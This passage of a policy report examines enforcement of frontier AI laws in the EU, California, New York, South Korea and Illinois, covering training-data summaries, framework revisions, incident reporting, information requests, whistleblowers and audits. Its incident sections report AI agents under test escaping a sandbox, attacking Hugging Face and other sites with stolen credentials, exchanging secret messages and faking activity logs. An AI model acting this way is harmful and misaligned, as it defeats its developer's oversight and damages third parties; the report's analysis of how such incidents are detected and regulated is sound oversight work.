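Outsiders can check one EU duty fairly easily. Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used to train its model, using a template from the AI Office. In December 2025, the advocacy group Open Future complained in an opinion piece, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models since August without a meaningful summary.

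More summaries have appeared since. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has found 80 in its running survey, *GPAI Training Transparency*. It also lists 46 models that in its preliminary view need a summary but for which it found none. The lab grades summaries for transparency and usefulness using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The summaries for OpenAI's language models get C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Those for the latest models from Pleias, a small French developer that trains on openly licensed text, get A+ for both, so a company can complete the template well if it is willing to describe its data.

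All 46 models without a summary come from companies on the Commission's list of Code signatories. The lab may have searched hardest among those companies, and the template is separate from the Code. Even so, the AI Office has little reason to assume from this result that signatories need less monitoring. Meta's grade is almost identical to Anthropic's, although Meta refused to sign the Code and Anthropic signed it.

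The missing summaries are only partly consistent with firms waiting for fines before they comply. Anthropic's six missing summaries are for models released between August 2025 and February 2026, and the lab has found summaries for Anthropic's newer models. But OpenAI has a summary for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the lab could find none for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026.

### South Korea's grace period

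South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its duties for "high-performance AI" start at 10^26 training operations, the same threshold the US states use. Operators of such systems may have to maintain a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

Critics of South Korea's AI Basic Act had asked for a moratorium on its duties. The Ministry of Science and ICT refused and offered a grace period on fines instead (Yoo 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*). The ministry published five guidelines with the detailed rules and opened a support desk. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an early draft of those rules had mentioned a grace period as a way to limit confusion and the burden on companies.

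The suspended fines reach only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), according to Park (2026). A large developer would hardly notice such a fine, so postponing it does little to weaken deterrence. But the grace period also suspends fact-finding investigations, as Yoo (2026) notes in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. This is probably the greater loss, because the ministry gives up a way to learn which companies are struggling and which are ignoring the law.

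The two grace periods also differ in whether their end date is fixed. EU developers knew from the start that they could be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover from a set date, which gave them a reason to take part in the dialogues. South Korea has promised "at least one year", so a company there that expects an extension has less reason to hurry.

### Whether guidance should come first

The case for starting with guidance is that the duties are vague and safety practice is new. If a regulator fines a company for failing to reduce systemic risk "enough", other companies learn little about how much would have been enough. Officials who wrote detailed binding rules now would also partly be guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of developers' safety frameworks uncertain and notes that they rarely set numerical limits on risk, unlike those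 in aviation or nuclear power.

Companies also hold much of the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while the state checks their claims. The checking is the weaker part so far. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

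Critics worry that firms will do only what guidance lists. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what industry was already doing became law. Signing a code also doesn't make a company a leader in safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Mistral came last despite signing the whole Code, and Meta came fourth without signing any of it. The ranking is only weak evidence, because the institute campaigns on AI risk and its grades do not measure adherence to the Code.

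Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 per cent. Guidance built only from existing promises could therefore ask for up to three times as much as the median framework offers. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, which is slow for this industry but quicker than amending the Act.

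Another objection is that regulated firms help to write the guidance. The Code's signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply it. The pool of experts is also small. Of the people credited in *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another writer has joined Cal OES, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. But independent experts drafted the Code, and the complaints from Meta and xAI suggest that industry did not get everything it wanted. Regulators have to ask developers how their models work, but they can publish drafts and name who asked for each change.

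The objection that a grace period rewards delay follows from the inequality in the first section. While the fine F is zero, a company gains from a breach whenever B > p × R, so only the risk to its reputation or business deters it. A developer that pays for compliance in the first month bears a cost that a rival can put off for a year. Defenders of grace periods reply that companies need the time to hire staff and build procedures, and that any company that waits risks being unprepared when fines begin.

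The reply is convincing for cybersecurity, which can take many months to improve. It is weak for training-data summaries, because a developer already knows much of what it trained on and the template for the summaries came out before the duty began. A regulator could set a short grace period for documents and a longer one for internal work such as improving cybersecurity, although neither the EU nor South Korea divided its first year this way.

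### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 lets companies set more of their own rules than the EU Code does, because it requires large developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves. A dispute over one of these frameworks began within six weeks of the law taking effect.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes this as the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the rating required further safeguards and that OpenAI released the model without them. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

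Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied any breach. The company argued that the framework requires those safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

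Even if both sides had agreed on the wording, OpenAI would have had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and it admits that it has no definitive test for this. It relied on substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A court that accepted OpenAI's reading would still have to decide how sure a developer must be that a capability is absent.

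SB 53 names no official interpreter of a company's framework. The company interprets it first, because it has to apply the framework before every launch. Cal OES receives reports but has no clear power to rule on what a framework means. If the Attorney General interprets it differently, the Attorney General can sue, and a judge then decides. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating, so other developers still have no public answer.

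A judge interpreting unclear text in a company's framework could draw on two conflicting traditions. In contract cases, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. When the state seeks a penalty, they usually want the defendant to have had fair warning, which supports reading unclear text in the defendant's favour. A framework isn't a contract, but the defendant wrote the words it says were unclear, so its complaint about lack of warning is hard to believe. Reading the text against the company seems the better default, because otherwise careless drafting would give the company more freedom.

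Developers can respond to that default by promising less. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Guidance could settle many ambiguities in developers' safety frameworks before the next launch. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before it released the model. The Attorney General could announce that a company's interpretation of its framework will count in its favour if the company published it there in advance, but not if it first appeared alongside the model it was used to justify. This statement would not bind courts, but it would give developers a reason to look for ambiguities early.

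### Studies of kept and changed promises

The Codex dispute concerned one promise at one company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight promises that 16 companies had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as safety testing, security and public reporting. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point only where it had published enough evidence. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 75.6 per cent of them and resolved the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

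The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this promise as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure must be right, because with eleven companies at zero and none above two points out of three, the average cannot exceed 21 per cent.

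A company that scored zero in this study may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it without disclosing that it did, and there are good reasons for a company not to describe its defences in public. Some high scores are also uninformative. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many of them made no models that produce either. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the promises.

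Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For the eight revisions that came with some explanation from the company, Zhu checked whether a reader of the explanation alone would learn of each material change:

strict silent rate = (changes not mentioned + changes mentioned only vaguely) ÷ all material changes

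The strict rate was 252 out of 392, or 64 per cent. The rate for changes that the company did not mention at all was 30 per cent. Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies left 70 per cent of weakenings unexplained, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, set a threshold at AI that speeds up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the pace of 2020 to 2024. It later dropped the number and the dates, but said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

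A weakening can be sensible if a company has learned that a test is useless. The exact percentages also warrant some caution. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, helped with the first round of coding, Claude models ran all the reliability checks, and Anthropic's framework is among those studied. No second person coded the changes independently. The models' coding differed most on whether an explanation was clear or vague, which affects the 64 per cent figure more than the 30 per cent one.

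SB 53's duty to justify changes does not seem to have made them easier to follow. The strict silent rate was 60 per cent for revisions completed before 2026 and 67 per cent for later ones, but one group had only three revisions and the other five, so the difference may be due to chance. A company can meet the duty by explaining in general terms why it revised its framework. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic comes close to this when it publishes a marked-up copy showing all its edits, but it did not publish one for its largest revision.

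To prove a breach, an official needs the exact framework text that applied on the day it happened. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a framework file with altered text under the same web address or version label. Two of the nine changes were material. Under the Code, signatories send the AI Office each update within five business days, so it can build its own archive. California requires companies to publish their frameworks on their websites, so state officials need to save copies themselves.

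## Incident reports, information requests and whistleblowers

Officials can read a developer's promises in its archived framework, but they need facts from inside the company to learn what it did. Those facts can come from incident reports, information requests or whistleblowers.

| Route | What it can reveal | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm reports because the law requires it | An event soon after it happened, in the firm's own words | The firm notices the event, and the legal definition covers it | The firm misses the event, reads the definition narrowly or keeps quiet |
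| The regulator asks | Documents and explanations on a subject that officials choose | Officials know which firm to ask and what to ask about | The firm answers vaguely or wrongly, and officials cannot tell |
| An insider or outsider tells | Facts that the firm has hidden or overlooked | Somebody knows, has a channel and can bear the consequences | Nobody outside a small team knows, or those who know are afraid |

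### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* relates OpenAI's account. To measure how well its models could hack, the company switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and used stolen credentials, among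 other means, to break in.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. A duty on OpenAI to report the incident could not have helped during those days, because OpenAI did not yet know its test was involved.

Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some agents faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators could study only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Only an authority that can compel answers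 is likely to obtain the missing information. California's Attorney General has since opened an investigation.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a hearing in the state legislature that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that has already happened. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI lost control of its models, but the event didn't qualify because it caused no death or bodily injury.

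The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Faking logs seems to fit this description, but the deception counts only if it occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. It is doubtful that this exclusion covers the faked logs, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether models would falsify records.

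The outcome then depends on the condition about risk. SB 53 counts unsupervised cyberattacks among the causes of catastrophic risk, and an attack on a company by hundreds of agents, some of which falsify their records, arguably makes a disaster more likely. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself. LawAI thinks a developer cannot judge this with confidence. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings at the end of August. But Cal OES has not changed its position since, and told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

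New York and Illinois could not have required a report, because their laws were not yet in force. If the same thing happened in 2027, the result would probably be the same as in California, because both laws largely copy California's definitions. New York's deception clause has the same condition about increased catastrophic risk. The two states' shorter deadlines apply only to events that meet the definition.

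Under the EU AI Act's own definition of a serious incident, OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack either. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, and there is no sign of a serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category, "serious harm to property", probably does not cover an attack that caused no physical damage. Whether OpenAI had to report therefore depends on the broader reading in the Commission's guidelines and the Code. The guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters and cyberattacks" as examples of a serious cybersecurity breach. LawAI reads "self" as a sign that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. On that reading OpenAI had to report, and it did inform the AI Office.

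The Act applies to models on the EU market. The incident could fall under it because GPT-5.6 Sol took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The Code requires a report if a model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to a serious breach. A report would also have to describe the internal model that did most of the damage, since it would make little sense otherwise. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could also have argued that the Act didn't apply, because OpenAI never meant to release that internal model. An incident that involved only internal models might go unreported.

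Because OpenAI had signed the Code, it could not easily reject the broader reading. Meta disclosed a similar breakout but had not signed it. Meta must still report under the Act, though it could argue that only the Act's narrower wording binds it.

### Proposals to widen the definition

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it began supporting only after the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. A Business Insider writer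 saw the request as a way for OpenAI to advertise how good its models are at hacking.

OpenAI's wording is narrow and might not cover every case in which a model escapes its developer's controls. In the same week that it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the company said that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. That model broke OpenAI's rules but may not have compromised anyone else's security or secrets. LawAI proposes that California require a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls, even if no harm follows, and after any autonomous cyberattack.

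| Definition | Intrusion into Hugging Face | Escape and post to GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | Not reportable, according to Cal OES | Not reportable without injury or increased catastrophic risk |
| AI Act, statutory text | Probably not reportable, because no physical property was damaged | Not reportable |
| AI Act, as the guidelines and Code read it | Reportable | Unclear, since neither text settles whether near misses count |
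| OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 | Reportable | Probably not reportable |
| LawAI's proposal for SB 53 | Reportable | Reportable |

LawAI's version has the advantage that engineers can observe whether a model got past a control, but not whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. However, models under test try to get around restrictions fairly often, so a small office could receive many reports about minor workarounds. LawAI would also have developers report any other event they consider important for public safety. This again relies on their judgement, but a developer could hardly claim that the standard was unclear, since it depends on the developer's own opinion.

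The issue is still unresolved in California, where Executive Order N-9-26 asks a state agency to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers this kind of loss of control.

Even under a wider definition of an incident, reports would contain fairly little detail. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. The law does not authorize Cal OES to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, but they choose which assessments to carry out, so a company that examines its risks less closely will have less to report.

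Outsiders cannot yet tell what Cal OES's silence about incidents means. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Developers that have sent no incident reports may have had no qualifying incidents, so the problem of null compliance arises here too.

### Requests for information under the AI Act

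Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request information from providers of general-purpose models without waiting for them to report. It can ask for the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Act sets no standard deadline, so the Commission can give a firm more time to explain its security than to hand over a file. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before a request goes out. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it needs information for its work.

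A provider that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined as much as one that breaks the underlying duty. The European Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, according to its *Article 101* page. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine of 3 per cent is €600 million. Lawyers may answer on a provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any mistakes.

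In EU competition cases, a company may leave a simple request for information unanswered, though it can be fined if it answers and misleads the Commission. It must reply to a request made by decision. The AI Act now allows both kinds of request for AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision. Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces the new provision, which lets the office act "by simple request or by decision". A Mondaq legal briefing describes the consequences as much the same as in competition law.

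Article 91, which covers models, does not mention the two forms. Under it, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 provides for a fine if it does not. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests were nevertheless titled "Simple request for information". The text of the Act gives little support to the view that a recipient can stay silent, though a competition lawyer might read the title that way.

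Competition law suggests another limit. In *Orkem* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit an infringement. If judges apply the same principle to AI, the office could ask OpenAI when its staff first saw unusual activity and what they did next, but could not make the company confirm that its safeguards were inadequate.

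### The first requests and their results

The AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* on 26 August that the requests had gone out. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, published that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

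Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety and security: how they protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how they monitor them once they are on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had joined none of the AI Office's informal dialogues. These companies were asked how they comply with copyright rules and told to provide the summaries. Press reports say more than 30 companies were contacted altogether, so the second group may account for nearly all of them.

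The Commission has not published the recipients' names or their answers. It was reviewing the replies in October, and the recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Getting any answers from firms that had avoided all informal contact would be progress. In March, an official said that larger providers were also hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026).

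Counts of training-data summaries give a rough idea of what formal powers added. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that leading developers such as OpenAI and Google had published none. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) counted 39 summaries and 20 missing on 7 August, five days after fines became possible and before any request. The lab's later survey, described in the previous section, found 80 summaries and 46 missing. The number of summaries roughly doubled, but the share of models that had one fell from 66 per cent (39 of 59) to 63 per cent (80 of 126).

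The large developers seem to have acted because fines were approaching, before anyone received a letter. The later figures are weak evidence of the letters' effect, because the lab was checking more models by then and the summaries it found missing all belonged to signatories of the Code, who are probably not the companies that had avoided the AI Office.

In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions from a report by Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

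A regulator that asks a developer how many incidents it has had probably doesn't trust the developer to have reported them all. LawAI notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about an earlier one in May. In that incident, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Mission Local also mentions that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. An information request can fill such gaps, but only if officials already suspect that they exist.

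Officials also have to judge whether an answer is true. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk quotes, complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) helps a little. It lets the Commission use its information powers before it opens formal proceedings, and reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete or misleading answers. But often only the company's own staff could discover that the answers were misleading.

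### People who come forward

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that insiders are important in exposing misconduct. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. In health care, where informants can by law receive part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent. The study covers only frauds that were discovered. Of the employees named in its sources, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

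In 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing their vested equity (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*). OpenAI withdrew the terms after the article appeared.

Under SB 53, frontier developers may not stop certain employees from reporting concerns or punish them for doing so. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the firm with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

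The protection covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw the agents' message board would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects staff who report suspected violations of law. If Cal OES is right that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, failing to report it did not violate SB 53. The engineer could then be warning about something dangerous but lawful, and would have much weaker protection than a colleague in the safety department. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader. It also covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and it protects former employees and contractors.

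The EU's AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with a model provider, including contractors. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that they can submit a report in any EU language through a secure inbox, follow its progress and answer questions. A&O Shearman's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches* (2025) shows that the tool predates the office's enforcement powers. The inbox matters because a first tip is often incomplete. If the former Tarnwell employee had used one, an official could have asked where the engineer's note went. In a team of six, however, even an unnamed tip may identify its source to everyone who attended the meeting if it is detailed.

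Outsiders have more limited options. The AI Office's general complaints tool requires complainants to give their name and does not cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build products on a model can complain about those duties through a separate channel by submitting a signed form and giving reasons. If their complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear them before it closes the case. A company that a model has hacked, but that builds nothing on that model, cannot use either channel to complain about those duties. It can still write to the office, but the office has no similar duty to hear it.

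In California, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* offers a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. New York's law also lets the public report to DIGIT. However, the same high threshold applies to reports from the public, and a victim may not know whom to report. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it could describe an automated attacker but could not name OpenAI.

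The public will learn little from these reports. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary each year of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports by employees. There are so few developers that describing even one incident in detail might reveal which developer was involved, so officials have a reason to keep the summaries vague. Under Cal OES's current reading of the law, its first summary could also list no incidents, even though models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during the year it covers.

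### Protection for firms that report

Many lawyers would advise a developer against reporting more than it must. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how fear of legal liability and reputational damage can discourage developers from sharing safety information, and how protection could encourage them to share it. On this view, developers who have a duty to report but no such protection tend to withhold information.

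A simple calculation shows when it would. Let S be what an incident costs the developer once it becomes known, in lawsuits and lost customers. Let F be the fine for failing to report, and p the chance that the incident comes out anyway. Reporting costs S for certain, while silence costs p × (S + F) on average. A developer that looks only at money will therefore report if

p > S ÷ (S + F)

If S is $50 million and the fine is New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation, reporting pays only if the chance of exposure is above 98 per cent. If legal protection cut S to $1 million, the chance would only have to be above 50 per cent. A larger fine also lowers the threshold. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of up to €600 million, so with S at €50 million, the threshold could fall to about 8 per cent. When the duty does not clearly apply, F is close to zero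 and reporting almost never pays, however much the protection is worth.

OpenAI's conduct roughly fits the formula. It disclosed the attack on Hugging Face after Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so p was high. It did not report the RubyGems incident, which was less well known and fits the EU definition less clearly. Two cases cannot prove that the formula is right, and a company may also disclose an incident because its managers think it should.

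The reply to Kolt and colleagues is that regulators can raise p and F instead of excusing the firm. The best evidence, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008), supports both sides. It studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. These companies were disclosing breaches of well-established rules, so enforcement and immunity may both have less effect on a developer that is unsure whether an event must be reported.

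Protecting companies that report their own violations can allow unsafe practices to continue. In 2007, Southwest Airlines told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It did so under a programme that spares airlines a fine if they report a problem and stop it. According to the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General (2008), the airline kept flying the aircraft for days, and an FAA supervisor knowingly allowed it. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement.

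Liability also compensates those harmed. Hugging Face had to investigate and clean up an attack it did nothing to provoke, and a broad immunity for OpenAI would leave Hugging Face to cover those costs. The environmental programme avoids part of this problem because the agency can waive the punitive portion of a fine but still recover what the company gained from the violation. The programme also excludes violations that caused serious actual harm.

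Current AI rules offer developers much weaker protection. The EU Code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and SB 53 exempts reports from California's public records law, but neither prevents an authority from acting on what it reads. LawAI suggests that the AI Office promise to treat firms that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to focus on monitoring them rather than on sanctions. Requiring firms to report all incidents is important because a firm could otherwise earn goodwill by reporting only the least embarrassing ones.

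A workable rule would waive only the fine for a developer that reports an incident early, tells the truth and fixes the cause. Victims would keep their claims against the developer. The rule should give little credit for reporting an incident that is already public. Under this rule, OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by reporting the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office in July, but it could have gained a good deal by reporting the RubyGems incident in May.

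## Audits, inspections and model evaluations

If OpenAI had reported the RubyGems incident in May, the AI Office would have had only the company's own account of what went wrong. Only an outsider who can read the company's records or test its models can check such an account. Companies and lawmakers call almost any such check an audit, but the word covers several jobs that need different people and produce different evidence.

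In the strict sense, an audit compares what a firm did with a standard, such as a law or the firm's own safety framework. An inspection makes much the same comparison, but public officials carry it out under legal powers, often without notice. In a model evaluation, evaluators test the model itself by giving it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and recording what it does. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use, and reviewers look for gaps in it.

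| Check | Who does it | Access needed | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | A private auditor, usually hired by the firm | Internal records, old versions of documents, staff | Whether the firm followed the standard | Whether the standard was strict enough |
| Inspection | Public officials | Premises, computer systems, staff | What the firm is doing that day and whether its records match | What happens between visits |
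| Model evaluation | The developer, a contractor or a public institute | The model, ideally also with its safeguards switched off | What the model did under test conditions | Whether the firm followed its procedures, or whether the model has abilities the test failed to bring out |
| Review of a safety case | A regulator or independent expert | The argument and the evidence behind it | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Dangers that neither the writer nor the reviewer thought of |

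The "bias audits" under New York City's Local Law 144 are closer to evaluations than to audits, because they measure a hiring tool's results, not the employer's conduct. OpenAI's July hacking test was also an evaluation. An auditor would have checked whether the sandbox met the company's own security rules.

How much an evaluation reveals depends on the evaluator's access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers from those who can also examine and modify its internals. If a model refuses to help build a weapon, the first kind of evaluator sees the refusal, while the second can briefly retrain the model to stop refusing and then test whether it can provide that help.

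Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sets out several arguments an AI developer could make, including that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even without controls. A safety case for OpenAI's July test would have needed the argument about controls. Its main claim would have been that the models could not leave the sandbox, which depended on the software package service having no exploitable flaw. A reviewer could have asked for evidence about that service without knowing that a flaw existed.

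No US state law requires a safety case. The nearest legal equivalent is the model report under the EU Code of Practice, in which a developer must justify why it considers the remaining systemic risk acceptable.

A poor safety case can pass review. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open, and that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of service, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

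### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to verification. The Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act also includes independent audits, according to the National Law Review.

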